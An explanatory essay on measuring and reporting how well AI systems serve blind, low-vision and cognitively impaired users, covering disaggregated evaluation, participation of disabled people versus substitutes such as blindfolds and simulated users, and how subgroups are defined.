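# Measuring and reporting how well AI systems work for people with visual or cognitive impairments

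## Accessibility, performance and subgroup evaluation

Developers usually judge an AI system by counting how many test cases it gets right, with cases from all users combined. A subgroup evaluation reports this count separately for one set of users, such as blind people. The two results can differ widely for people with visual or cognitive impairments, because these users make up a small part of most test sets and often use the systems differently from everyone else.

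### The users

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, defines blindness in *Visual in Diverse Abilities and Barriers* as a substantial, uncorrectable loss of vision in both eyes. Most blind people have some vision, according to WebAIM's *Visual Disabilities*, though rarely enough to use a web page by sight. Low vision is a loss that interferes with everyday tasks and that glasses, medicine and surgery usually cannot correct. The US National Eye Institute's *Low Vision* gives reading and recognising faces as examples of these tasks. Some people with low vision cannot see the centre of their visual field, and others cannot see the edges. Researchers often study blind people and people with low vision together as blind and low-vision (BLV) people, most of whom have low vision.

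Statistics on "vision impairment" cover far more people than those who are blind or have low vision (BLV). The World Health Organization (WHO) reports in *Blindness and vision impairment* (2023) that at least 2.2 billion people have a vision impairment. That figure can't be used to estimate the number of BLV people because it includes people who only lack the right glasses, among them 826 million with presbyopia, the age-related loss of near focus.

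Blind people typically use a computer with a keyboard and a screen reader, which is software that turns what is on the screen into speech or Braille. Some people with low vision magnify the screen, so they see only a small part of it at a time, while others just enlarge the text. Such equipment and software is called assistive technology.

Cognitive impairment means lasting difficulty with memory, attention, language, reading or reasoning, and the conditions behind it have little in common. Intellectual disability involves slower learning and trouble with complex ideas. Dementia causes memory loss and difficulty following a conversation. A brain injury can damage memory or speech at any age. Dyslexia affects reading and spelling, but W3C's *Cognitive and learning in Diverse Abilities and Barriers* points out that a dyslexic person may have no trouble with equations. The same page lists autism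 and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and many people with the listed conditions are of ordinary intelligence. In Europe "learning disability" means intellectual disability, while elsewhere it is a general term for difficulty in learning. A score for "people with learning disabilities" may therefore describe different people depending on where the evaluator works, which is one reason an evaluation needs to state how it decides who belongs to a group.

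### What they use AI for

The best recent figures come from an American Foundation for the Blind survey of 1,735 adult AI users in the United States, conducted between July and October 2025. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) analysed the answers of the 290 blind or low-vision (BLV) respondents who use AI to describe images. Of these, 93% had it read text, 78% had it describe photographs, 78% had it describe scenes, and 76% used it for details of objects, such as what is in a can. About half (51%) used it every day, compared with 9% of the sighted users. The newer image-description tools run on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026), drawing on interviews with 19 BLV people, describes how ChatGPT, Gemini and two apps for blind users, Be My AI and Seeing AI, are starting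 to take over requests that once went to a relative, such as reading out a label. Blind people also use chatbots for the same things as everyone else, including emails, stories, songs and computer code, according to the review of earlier studies in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026).

The evidence is thinner for people with cognitive impairments. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports on the whole AFB sample, which included 228 people with ADHD and 58 with a learning disability, but only 9 with an intellectual disability. About 72% of all participants held at least a bachelor's degree. The survey can therefore show some of the ways people use AI, but gives little indication of how common those uses are among people who find reading or reasoning hard. Disabled students in the survey described using AI to summarise course texts or to help them focus. One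 valued a tutor that would break an assignment into "baby steps" and never lose patience.

Autistic adults use chatbots for information, help with writing and informal mental health support, according to *"I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words"* (2026). *NeuroBridge* (2025) cites an earlier study in which autistic workers preferred a language model's advice on communication to their colleagues', partly because the model was private and always available. Text simplification, which means rewriting a passage in shorter sentences and more common words, is an obvious use for a chatbot. W3C lists simplified text among the aids that people with cognitive disabilities use, along with software that highlights each phrase as it reads it aloud. People who find text hard can also use voice assistants, and *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) is a long-term case study of their use in Down syndrome.

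Computer-use agents, the newest addition, carry out a user's request by reading the screen, clicking and typing until they finish the task or stop without completing it. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind people such an agent for three weeks, with an interface compatible with their screen readers. The participants issued 1,258 commands, many of them for small office tasks like inserting a table in Word. People who have to listen to menu items one by one to find a command have good reason to want such an agent.

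### Three meanings of "accessible"

People who call an AI product accessible may mean that a disabled person can operate its interface, that its output is right for the photographs, speech or questions the person gives it, or that the person gets the result they wanted. Each meaning needs its own test because a product can pass one and fail another.

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are an established standard for interfaces, and lawmakers in several places draw on them. W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview* describes the current version, WCAG 2.2 of October 2023, which has 13 guidelines under four principles: content must be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Each guideline has testable success criteria at three levels (A, AA and AAA). W3C states that WCAG applies to the web interfaces of AI systems. A tester can use it to check that a screen reader finds and names the button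 that sends a question, but it was not meant for checking whether the chatbot's reply is true.

WCAG 2.2 has gaps even for interfaces. Its summary, which the standards body ASN reprints in *Information technology — W3C Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2*, says that the guidelines cannot meet the needs of people with every type, degree and combination of disability. W3C publishes separate advice for one large part of this gap, *Making Content Usable for People with Cognitive and Learning Disabilities*. It also wants the next version to cover more of those needs, but its *WCAG 3 Introduction*, updated in September 2026, describes the text as an incomplete draft that is still a few years from becoming a standard.

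Good output can sit behind a bad interface. Summing up earlier studies, *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports that AI image descriptions were often richer than what sighted people offer. Yet ChatGPT had unlabelled buttons and lacked the headings by which screen-reader users find their way around a page. (That was the version those studies looked at; interfaces change quickly.)

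A participant in the AFB survey used an app to get the directions on a tube of skin medicine. The interface worked, since the app took the picture and answered the question, but the answer was to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". Hanuschock and Silverman quote the participant as saying that the error was, luckily, obvious. A plausible wrong dose would have been much harder to catch.

Driverless cars show how a system can do its main job and still leave the user short of the goal. Among the AFB participants who had ridden in one, 75% of sighted riders called the experience fully accessible, compared with 49% of the 35 BLV riders. Silverman and colleagues report that the BLV riders complained mostly about finding the vehicle and getting out somewhere safe, problems that a record of how well the car drove would not show. One rider could not use the map pin in the app and so might be dropped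 off far from the destination.

Computer-use agents fail differently, by completing most of a task but not all of it. In the study by Kodandaram and colleagues, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, completed 52.5% of the commands. It partly completed another 34%, carrying out an average of 68.3% of the necessary steps before failing. Giving credit for each step would produce a respectable score, but the user who asked for custom margins would still have a document without them.

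A user can also reach the goal even when the product fails. One blind or low-vision participant in the AFB survey had to take an automated English test that warned sternly against having other applications open, so the participant closed the screen reader and hired a friend to click the buttons. An employer who counted only completed tests would have missed this failure.

It is sometimes unclear whether an evaluator should measure accessibility, performance or subgroup results. In *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 60 everyday computer tasks. It completed 47 in its normal mode, 25 when restricted to the keyboard, and 17 when it saw only a magnified part of the screen. The researchers imposed these limits because a blind or low-vision person cannot easily follow an agent that works by sight and mouse,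 or take over when it goes wrong. This is a good reason as long as people need to supervise agents. But someone who only wants a file renamed may not care how the agent does it. For that person, 47 out of 60 is the more relevant result, provided there is some other way to check the work.

### Disaggregated evaluation

Disaggregated evaluation is the general method for finding out whether a system serves some people worse than others. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, define it as assessing and reporting performance separately for different groups of people. They set aside a different kind of harm, in which a system's output stereotypes, demeans or omits a group. Research on how language models portray autism, such as *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026), addresses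 this second kind. A model can write about blind people with perfect respect and still misread every label they photograph. Both concerns can also arise in the same task. A chatbot that rewrites an autistic person's messages does what the user asked, but may also automate "masking", the hiding of autistic traits. Disaggregated scores will detect poor service, but they are the wrong tool for measuring harm in how a group is represented.

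The case for splitting the results is arithmetical. Let each group's share of the test cases be w and its score s. Then

aggregate score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where the shares add up to 1. Take an invented test of an image-description app with 970 sighted testers and 30 blind ones, each supplying the same number of photographs. The app describes 92% of the sighted testers' photographs correctly and 60% of the blind testers'. The aggregate is 0.97 × 92 + 0.03 × 60 = 91.04, or 91%. The performance gap between the groups is 32 percentage points, and it has pulled the aggregate down by less than one.

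The same weights determine how much a developer's improvement raises the aggregate. Raising the blind testers' score from 60% to 90% would add 0.9 points, less than the 0.97 points gained by raising the sighted testers' score by a single point, to 93%. The weights also affect rankings. A rival app that scores 91% for sighted testers and 85% for blind testers gets an aggregate of 90.8% and comes second, although it is far better for blind people and barely worse for sighted people. Because the weights are each group's share of the test set, a test with equal numbers of blind and sighted testers would have given the first app an aggregate of 76%.

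Reporting each group's scores separately solves only part of the problem, because the meaning of those scores depends on how the evaluator produced them. Barocas and colleagues identify eleven choices that evaluators make in producing them.

| Choice | What the evaluator decides |
|---|---|
| Goal | Whether to show that a gap exists or to look for its cause; whether to test a stated hypothesis or to explore |
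| Evaluator | The developer, an outside party, or both together |
| Timing | Before release or after it |
| Object | The whole system or one component, such as the text recognition inside a description app |
| Place | A laboratory or the setting where people use the system |
| Groups | Which characteristics define the groups, and which groups to report |
| Other factors | How to deal with whatever else affects the score, such as lighting |
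| Data | Reuse a dataset, scrape one, take records of actual use, or collect new data from people |
| Metrics | Which errors to count, and whether to state gaps in absolute or relative terms |
| Analysis | Bare scores, or scores with a measure of their uncertainty |
| Transparency | How much of the results, design, data and code to publish |

Their running example is face recognition, but several of the choices matter at least as much for disabled users. Collecting new data gives the evaluator the most control, yet they cite a study in which many disabled people could not record and upload the requested speech or video samples. The choice of metric changes how large a gap looks. In the invented test, the gap can be reported as 32 percentage points, or as the app failing five times as often on blind testers' photographs (40%) as on sighted testers' (8%).

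The choice about "other factors" is probably the one that most often spoils a conclusion, and the AFB survey is an example. Of 622 users of AI image descriptions, 90 (14%) said that a mistake by the AI had harmed them, including 21% of BLV users and 9% of nondisabled users. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that this is because BLV users cannot check a description by eye and more often rely on one for medical or financial papers. But BLV users also use the tools far more often, and a person who asks for descriptions every day has more chances to meet a harmful mistake than one who asks once a month, even if the model is equally accurate for both. We cannot tell from the survey how much of the gap comes from worse descriptions, because nobody scored the descriptions.

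## Whether people with disabilities must take part

An evaluator can find out how well an AI system works for blind people, or for people with dementia, by asking some of them to use it. Many evaluators instead use cheaper substitutes, such as sighted testers in blindfolds or a language model playing the user. Sears and Hanson observe in *Representing users in accessibility research* that specialists in human-computer interaction widely accept the need to study representative users. The reasons for doing so are stronger for some tests than for others.

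### The argument for participation

The case for participation runs as follows:

1. How well an AI system performs depends on what people put into it, what they want from it and how they use it.
2. Disabled people's inputs, tasks and ways of using a system differ from other people's.
3. Scores from other people therefore do not establish how well the system performs for disabled people.
4. The people who rely on a system bear the cost of its errors.
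5. No cheaper substitute captures the difference.
6. Disabled people must therefore take part in evaluating the systems they rely on.

How well an AI system performs clearly depends on how it is used. In tests by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, a computer-use agent running the same model completed far fewer tasks when it was given only a magnified part of the screen.

For some uses, there is good evidence that disabled people's use differs. Image-recognition models such as CLIP do worse on photographs taken by blind people. Tasks differ too, sometimes in ways that a sighted developer would not guess. Gamage, Do and colleagues (2023), in *What do Blind and Low-Vision People Really Want from Assistive Smart Devices?*, interviewed 24 blind and low-vision people and asked some of them about a research system that detects animal waste so that the user can avoid stepping in it. Two of the six people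 who rated this idea said they would mainly use it to find and pick up their guide dog's waste, which requires a more exact location than avoiding it does. Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *From White Canes to Edge AI*, a review of navigation aids, point out that COCO, a collection of photographs widely used for training object detectors, has no categories for kerbs, drop-offs or obstacles at head height, so a high score on COCO does not show that a detector can find them.

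Some uses of an AI system hardly differ between people with and without disabilities. A blind person asking about mortgage rates may type the same words as a sighted person, and both need the correct rate. But someone who listens to the answer can't skim a table of figures. An evaluator could reasonably rely on a general test for the accuracy of the answer and check only the presentation with blind users.

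Scores from people without disabilities are still evidence, even where they aren't conclusive. A model that misreads sharp, well-lit labels will almost certainly misread blurred ones, but reading sharp labels perfectly doesn't show that it can read blurred ones.

The claim about who bears the errors is more about fairness than measurement. *Position* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind person who hears from an AI system that a crossing is clear and has no immediate way to check before stepping out. This risk makes accurate evaluation more important, but it doesn't show who must take part. Car passengers are the ones hurt when a seat belt fails, and engineers still test seat belts on dummies. The claim does give disabled people a right to a say in which errors count most. For example, developers can set a navigation aid to warn of every possible obstacle, which overloads the listener,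 or only of likely ones, which misses some. The person who will walk with the aid has the strongest right to choose between these settings.

Whether people with disabilities must take part depends mostly on whether a substitute will do. Crash-test dummies are useful because their makers checked them against human bodies. A substitute for disabled users needs the same sort of check, which requires disabled people. So an evaluator may have good reason to use a substitute for a particular test, but can't use substitutes to avoid disabled participants altogether.

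### Mentioning a disability in the prompt

One easy way to bring disability into a test is to mention it in the questions. For *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) had the language model GPT-4o draft questions on education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, then checked them by hand. The final set has 234 neutral questions, each with nine variants that name a type of disability, for a total of 2,106 variants. For example, one neutral question is about how parents can support children's education at home, and one of its variants is about how they can do this for children with vision impairments.

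The researchers gave both versions to 21 models and automatically scored the answers for positive or negative tone, how favourably they portrayed people, and quality. Another language model judged quality based on accuracy, relevance, completeness and clarity. The main result is the share of pairs in which the disability version scored at least 5% lower. For quality, this share ranged from 23% with Phi-3.5-mini to 57% with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model tested. Across the models, it was 37% for questions about vision and 48% for questions about speech impairments. Some failures were obvious, such as an answer that recommended captions and sign-language interpreters for people with visual impairments.

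The shares are hard to interpret as bias because they count the pairs in which the score fell but not those in which it rose. If the two scores differed only by chance, the disability version would still score lower in up to half of the pairs, and the shares for tone are not far above that, mostly between 50% and 60%. Panda and colleagues also compared average scores for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the vision questions and found a significant drop in quality, which is better evidence. But the two versions are not equally difficult. Advice on teaching a child with low vision takes specialist knowledge, and a model might do worse on it as it would on any other specialist question.

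AccessEval tests how a model responds when a question mentions a disability. That matters to people who want advice about a disability, but it doesn't measure how well the model serves disabled people. Many of the questions come from other people, such as parents or teachers, and nobody in the test sends a photograph, listens to an answer or acts on it.

*I Am Not a Kiddo!* (Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real user by disclosing the disability in the first person. The researchers asked five models 500 academic questions, with and without one of 26 disclosures. Some disclosures were short statements ("I have dyslexia"), and others were earlier requests in the same conversation, such as one about screen reader settings. In one example, the model was asked to derive the Black–Scholes equation, which gives the price of a financial option, and did so in full. When the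 same question followed one about a screen reader, the answer had no equations and compared options to insurance. Screen readers can read out properly formatted equations, so the user had given no reason to remove them.

How often this happens is less clear. The study's main index measures lost technical content on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged 0.34. But the index can't go below zero, and two answers to the same question would also score above zero if the model worded them differently. With one answer per condition, the study can't separate the effect of the disclosure from this ordinary variation. Reading level is a better guide because it can move in either direction. It fell by an average of 0.86 of a US school grade, though a few of the disclosures mentioned a preference for plain language. This suggests a slight simplification overall and a drastic one in some cases. An evaluator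 can look for such cases without recruiting anyone, and probably should, since a test that never mentions disability would miss them.

### Garbled messages

*Assistive Prompt Mediation* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests how well a model can rewrite a typed or dictated message to say what the person meant. Someone with dyslexia, low vision or a motor impairment may send a message that is misspelled, shortened or incomplete, and speech recognition adds more errors. Earlier tests mostly measured whether a model could still answer such a message. This one measures whether the rewrite keeps the person's intent, whether it takes less effort to read or correct, and whether it adds details the person never gave.

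Ten models rewrote more than 40,000 messages in eight languages. This test was a real advance on testing with clean prompts. The models often kept the main intent but made the message longer or more complex, or filled it with assumptions. A test that only checked the intent would have passed many of these rewrites, even though they leave the user with more text to check.

An evaluator who garbles a clear message knows what the rewrite should say, but when a real person sends a garbled message, only that person knows for certain what they meant. The sender is also the one who can tell whether a longer rewrite is a help or a nuisance. A person with dyslexia who has the text read aloud may not mind an extra sentence, while someone with a poor memory might lose track of the message.

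### Blindfolds and simulated sight loss

*Can blindfolded users replace blind ones in product testing?* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared blindfolded sighted people with blind people as users of E-Gaze, glasses that simulate eye contact for a wearer who can't see. Pairs of people talked about an everyday topic for ten minutes and then filled in questionnaires about the conversation. In 20 pairs, a sighted person talked with someone who was blind or had low vision, and in another 20, with someone in a blindfold. The blindfolded participants had significantly better conversations by this measure, so testing with them alone would have given overly favourable results.

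In other studies, blindfolded people did worse than blind people. Qiu and colleagues describe a trial of a navigation system in which five blind people did significantly better than five blindfolded ones, because they already had skills for finding their way without sight. In another trial, blind people were much faster than blindfolded people at recognising symbols by touch. Since blindfolded testers can do better or worse than blind people depending on the task, an evaluator can't correct their scores by a fixed amount.

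Some comparisons found no significant difference between people with and without disabilities, but these studies were often small, and one had only eight people in each group. Groups can also get the same scores while behaving differently. *Representing Users in Accessibility Research* cites studies in which blind and blindfolded people made errors at similar rates but used different strategies and commands. A developer who redesigned a menu to suit the blindfolded testers could therefore make it worse for blind users.

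Researchers simulate low vision with headsets that blur or block part of the wearer's view. *A Systematic Review of Extended Reality (XR)* (2021) reports that participants in these simulations averaged 29 years old, while the blind and low-vision people they stood in for averaged 60. Only 40% of the studies used a display that follows the wearer's eyes. In the rest, wearers could avoid the simulated loss by moving their eyes, but a person with a damaged retina can't avoid real vision loss that way.

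Blindfolded testers can still find obvious faults in an early prototype, and many of the studies that used them were early trials. If a sighted person in a blindfold can't find the start button by touch, the developer has a fault to fix before asking a blind person to test the prototype.

### AI-simulated users

Language models can also simulate users. *UXAgent* (2025) describes a system that generates many simulated users to test a website's usability. Its developers intend it for pilot sessions, so that researchers can improve a study before running it with real people, and they say it should not replace those people.

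That caution fits the general evidence. According to *The Personality Trap* (2026), some earlier studies found that language models answer much as human participants do, while others found that they fail systematically. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who gave the same tasks to an AI agent, and concluded that the simulated customers were unreliable proxies. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) tested simulated first clicks on an interface and found that giving the model a defined persona or asking it to reason had only superficial effects. None of these studies was about disability, but if a defined persona changes so little, telling a model to behave like a blind person is unlikely to make it behave like one.

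*ScreenAudit* (2025) also notes a practical obstacle to simulating disabled users, which is that a language model can guess how an interface would respond to people with different abilities but can't itself try out a screen reader, an eye tracker or a switch. The ScreenAudit tool partly gets around this by running a real screen reader through an app and having the model analyse the output, which is what a blind user would hear. This doesn't show whether the user would understand it or give up halfway. *Bridging the Interpretation Gap in Accessibility Testing* (2026) finds that existing simulators concentrate on recommendation systems and general behaviour, and leave out the frustration of a disabled person using a faulty interface.

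A simulated user is also most likely to show difficulties that people have already written about, because the model behind it learned from text. It could easily miss something like the guide-dog owners' use for a waste detector. *NeuroDivSim* (2026), a tool that lets designers explore how people with different ways of thinking might use an interface, sensibly shows designers the assumptions built into the model so that they can question and edit them, and it does not claim to speak for neurodivergent people.

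### Recorded data from disabled people

Recordings are the best substitute for live participants because the inputs come from people with disabilities. VizWiz, for example, is a collection of photographs and questions from blind people. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) used a multilingual version of it to test nine models, which have since been superseded. Qwen2-VL was correct about 45% of the time in languages with plenty of training text and 43% in those with little. PaliGemma's figures were 20% and 11%. Without recordings, blind people would have had to repeat their questions for each model, including any tested later.

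A recording doesn't show what the person would do next. If a label is cut off at the edge of a photograph, a good assistant should ask for another picture, and the evaluator then needs to know whether a blind person can follow the instructions and take a better one. Live use also reveals problems that still pictures can't. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which blind people used ChatGPT through live video and found it more reliable in still scenes than in moving ones. A collection of photographs would have tested it only on still scenes.

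Recorded data can replace live testing when the question is whether a model can read or recognise what blind people photograph, but not when the result depends on a conversation or on what the user does with the answer. Recordings also go out of date as people learn to ask AI systems for more. Disabled people still have to take part, because they make the recordings, but each set of recordings can be used in many tests.

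### How rare participation is

Four reviews give an idea of how often researchers have involved disabled people. Gamage and colleagues reviewed devices and apps that use computer vision to help blind and low-vision people understand their surroundings. *Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research* (2024) covers AI assistive technology for people with visual impairments. Zandi and colleagues compared 22 navigation systems. Aljedaani and Mollik's *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) covers uses of language models such as describing images or repairing faulty web pages.

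| Review | What it counted | With disabled participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gamage and colleagues | 646 studies, 2020 to mid-2022 | 105 (16%) |
| *Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research* | 85 papers | 16 (19%) |
| Zandi and colleagues | 22 navigation systems | 5 (23%) |
| Aljedaani and Mollik | 33 studies, to November 2025 | 9 (27%) |

The reviews cover different kinds of research, so the rising percentages don't show improvement. The reviews also count a study no matter how few disabled participants it had. The participants in one of the nine web studies were 34 students and one person with low vision. (The abstract of that review says 38 studies, but its methods and tables cover 33.) In the five navigation studies, 58 of the 82 participants were blind or had low vision.

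People with cognitive impairments are almost entirely missing. None of the nine web studies lists a participant with a cognitive impairment, and only one of the 33 refers to W3C's advice on making content usable for people with cognitive and learning disabilities.

Involvement at the start of a project is even rarer. Of the 646 studies that Gamage and colleagues reviewed, only 38 (6%) involved blind or low-vision (BLV) people in early design, when researchers decide what a system is for. To see whether this mattered, they compared the number of studies on each task with how useful their 24 interviewees thought the task was. The correlation was 0.14 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match), too weak to distinguish from zero. It was slightly higher among studies with BLV participants, particularly those that involved them in the design.

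This is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. Only six people rated each task, and ratings from so few people are erratic, which tends to lower a correlation. AFB cites the review as showing that researchers concentrated on handling objects and on mobility, while blind people most wanted help with text and obstacles. But 101 of the studies were about detecting obstacles, which is part of mobility, and another 89 were about reading text. The clearer gaps were in smaller tasks. Interviewees wanted help with finding an empty seat, sorting items and checking their own appearance, and none of these was on the review's list of tasks from the 646 studies.

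### Objections

Some developers may expect better general models to close the gap without special effort. They are partly right, since a model that can handle almost any blurred photograph will handle most of those that blind people take. In AccessEval, larger models gave better answers to the disability questions, but their tone did not improve, and the test included few large models and no current ones. Hu and colleagues argue that greater capability won't be enough, because an assistant for blind people must also ask for more evidence or decline to act when it should. Their analysis covers 778 tasks from 417 publications, which only show what researchers have worked on, so their claim about future models is a prediction. But greater capability wouldn't help in one of their examples, where a system that describes a street from stored images can't detect that someone dug up the pavement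 yesterday.

Even if people expect a gap to close, somebody has to run a test to find out whether it did.

The difficulty and expense of involving disabled people is a more serious objection. Qiu and colleagues note that disabled participants are hard to find, that some can't easily travel to a laboratory, that there may be too few for a rigorous experiment, and that people with dementia may struggle to describe their experience. Recruiting online is easier, but *Participant Recruitment in Accessibility Research* warns that researchers can't verify how platforms such as Prolific screen their members, and that impostors can use generative AI to give convincing answers. Paying participants need not cost much. Gamage and colleagues gave each interviewee a gift card worth 50 Australian dollars for about an hour, or 1,200 dollars for all 24. Staff time for recruiting and interviewing would add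 to this, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of developing most AI products. These obstacles are a reason to run cheaper tests first and keep live sessions for what only they can show, but they hardly justify claiming that a product works for blind people when no blind person has tried it.

Repeated studies can also exhaust a small community. *Participant Recruitment in Accessibility Research* reports that researchers return to some participants so often that they become overburdened, while the people recruited still do not reflect the diversity of disabled people. More studies of the same kind would make both problems worse. Evaluators can reduce the load by recruiting beyond the usual volunteers and by sharing recordings, if the participants consented to reuse. They can also run an automatic checker first, so that a blind tester does not spend an hour finding unlabelled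 buttons that the checker would have found in seconds.

Disabled testers can be mistaken about a product, too. In *Are Users the Gold Standard for Accessibility Evaluation?*, Aizpurua, Arrue and colleagues (2014) had 11 legally blind people use four restaurant websites. The participants' ratings matched the experts' for two of the four. A person may be satisfied with a page without knowing what it left out. An evaluation therefore needs to record what participants managed to do as well as their opinions, and to check independently whether the system's answers were right.

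The last objection is that a few participants can't represent a whole group. This is correct if the aim is to estimate how often a system fails, because a handful of people will give only a very rough figure. But one blind person who can't finish a task disproves the claim that every blind person can. A few people can also reveal a need that nobody had thought of. Researchers at Georgia Tech (2026) planned an AI assistant for a programming course with five students, two of them blind and three with low vision, and two teachers from a school for the blind. The students wanted help finding their way around the screen and locating mistakes in their code, but they did not want the assistant to do the work for them. The developers now have something definite to build and test, but they still don't know how many blind students would agree, or whether the same assistant would suit a person who lost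 their sight at 70 and has never used a screen reader.

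## Which people make up a subgroup

A blind student and a person who lost their sight at 70 may get very different results from the same AI assistant, and an evaluator has to decide whether to report their results together. An evaluator can define a group in four main ways: by a diagnosis or clinical measurement, by what people find difficult, by how they describe themselves, or by the access they need and the assistive technology they use. Because each definition covers different people, two evaluators can test the same product on "people with vision impairments" and get different scores without either making a mistake.

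### Diagnosis or clinical measurement

In Japan, local governments issue physical disability certificates based on a doctor's examination. Saito and Imahashi (2025), in *Characteristics of the Washington Group Short Set in Assessing Functional Difficulty*, give the criteria for sight, which rely partly on a visual acuity scale where 1.0 is normal. A person qualifies for the most severe grade if their better eye scores 0.01 or less with glasses. The mildest grade includes people with up to 0.6 in one eye and almost no sight in the other.

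A clinical rule applies the same standard to everyone, whatever they think of their own sight. Doctors can also distinguish conditions that look alike in a questionnaire, such as dementia and ADHD, which both make it hard to concentrate. But the rule excludes anyone who hasn't seen the right doctor, and an evaluator can learn little from a diagnosis alone about what a person can do. Someone with a visual acuity of 0.6 in one eye can probably read a medicine label without help, while someone with 0.01 almost certainly can't. Both hold the certificate, so an evaluator who relies on it also needs to record the grade.

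### Functional questions

Another approach is to ask people how hard they find basic activities. The Washington Group on Disability Statistics, a United Nations group of national statistical agencies, wrote a set of questions that about 100 countries have used in a census or survey. *The Washington Group Short Set on Functioning (WG-SS)* (2020) has six questions, one of which is "Do you have difficulty seeing, even if wearing glasses?" The others cover hearing (with a hearing aid, if used), walking or climbing steps, remembering or concentrating, washing or dressing, and communicating in one's usual language. The possible answers are "no difficulty", "some difficulty", "a lot of difficulty" and "cannot do at all". By the usual cut-off, a person counts as disabled if they give either of the last two answers to at least one question.

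The questions avoid the word "disability", which people understand differently and which carries a stigma in some places. They also don't ask for a diagnosis, so people who have a difficulty but don't know its cause can still report it.

The cut-off has an enormous effect on the size of the group. In 2022 the US Census Bureau tried out a version of these questions alongside its existing yes-or-no questions. Steinweg, Young and colleagues (2023), in *2022 American Community Survey Content Test Evaluation Report*, give the share of people that each rule counted as disabled. (The Bureau added a question on living independently to the Washington Group's six, which affects only the figures for any disability.)

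| Rule | Any disability | Seeing | Remembering or concentrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A lot of difficulty" or worse | 8.1% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| "Yes" to the existing questions | 13.9% | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| "Some difficulty" or worse | 31.7% | 16.3% | 15.3% |

Moving the cut-off to "some difficulty" makes the vision group almost ten times as large, so only about a tenth of the larger group has a lot of difficulty seeing. Suppose that an image-description app is right 60% of the time for that tenth and 90% of the time for the rest of the group. The group's score would be 87%, which hides how poorly the app works for the people with the most trouble seeing. Jennifer Madans, a founding member of the Washington Group, has defended the stricter cut-off on similar grounds, out of concern that people with less severe disabilities would otherwise "overwhelm" the averages (quoted in Landes, Swenor and Hall,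 2024, *Performance of the Washington Group Questions in Measuring Blindness and Deafness*). An evaluator with enough participants can avoid the problem by reporting a separate score for each level of difficulty.

Landes and colleagues argue that the strict cut-off misses people it is meant to find. Of 642 American adults who had said in a national health survey that they were blind, 36% answered "some difficulty" or "no difficulty" to the Washington Group's question about seeing, so by the usual rule they had no vision disability. Landes and colleagues want US federal surveys to stop using the Washington Group's questions until researchers find out why. *Differences in need for and access to eye health services*, a survey of older people in northern Uganda, similarly found that many participants whom clinicians had identified as blind or severely visually impaired reported some difficulty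 or none.

The questions worked better in Japan, where only 23 of 189 people with a certificate for vision impairment (12%) gave one of the two mildest answers. Some of the Americans may have answered based on how well they get by, since a blind person who does everything with a screen reader might feel little difficulty. Others may have been blind in only one eye. Evaluators who want to find blind people should also ask directly about blindness and low vision.

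The set is weaker still for cognitive impairments. It has one question on memory and concentration and none on reading, so a dyslexic adult with a good memory could answer "no difficulty" to all six questions and still struggle with a chatbot's long reply. The Washington Group acknowledges in *Will the WG Short Set capture all people experiencing difficulty in functioning?* that the questions also miss many people with psychosocial difficulties. Its Extended Set covers anxiety, depression, pain and fatigue, according to *Analytic Guidelines* (2020). An evaluator testing a chatbot would do well to add a question about reading.

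### Self-identification

The simplest rule is to ask people whether they consider themselves disabled. *A comparative analysis of self-identification and functional measures of disability* (Rennane and Morris, 2025) compared answers to this question with answers to the Washington Group questions in a 2023 national sample of US adults. Among people under 70 who called themselves disabled, 62% fell below the Washington Group cut-off for disability. Most of this 62% reported a physical disability. Rennane and Morris suggest that the group includes people with back problems, chronic fatigue or conditions that come and go, whom a short list of activities easily misses.

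Asking people whether they are disabled also misses some of them. About a third of those who met the cut-off did not consider themselves disabled. Of this third, 47% had a lot of difficulty remembering or concentrating, and 31% had a lot of difficulty seeing. 62% had a job, compared with 20% of those who met the cut-off and considered themselves disabled. An evaluator who advertises for "disabled volunteers" could therefore miss many of the people whose difficulties matter most in a test of chatbots or description apps.

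The wording of the question also affects who is in the subgroup. In the AFB survey, Silverman and colleagues counted anyone who reported "a disability or health condition" as disabled. Chronic health conditions were the largest category, with 524 of the 1,070 people in the disabled group. A person with asthma would belong to that group but has no obvious reason to find a chatbot harder to use than anyone else does.

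### Access needs and assistive technology

An evaluator can also group people by how they use a product, for example whether they use a screen reader, magnify the screen, or need short sentences. This is probably the best way to group people when testing an interface, because an unlabelled button causes the same trouble for every screen reader user, whether they lost their sight to glaucoma or an injury.

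However, the tools people use don't always match what they need. Among the people in Rennane and Morris's survey who called themselves disabled and also met the Washington Group cut-off, 32% had an unmet need for assistive technology. A rule based on the equipment people already have would exclude them. It would also include people who aren't disabled, because many such tools are now ordinary consumer products. In the AFB survey, 26% of nondisabled respondents used AI for visual descriptions, and 39% used AI captions. It is better to ask people what they need in order to read or operate something, and then what they use.

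### Hard cases

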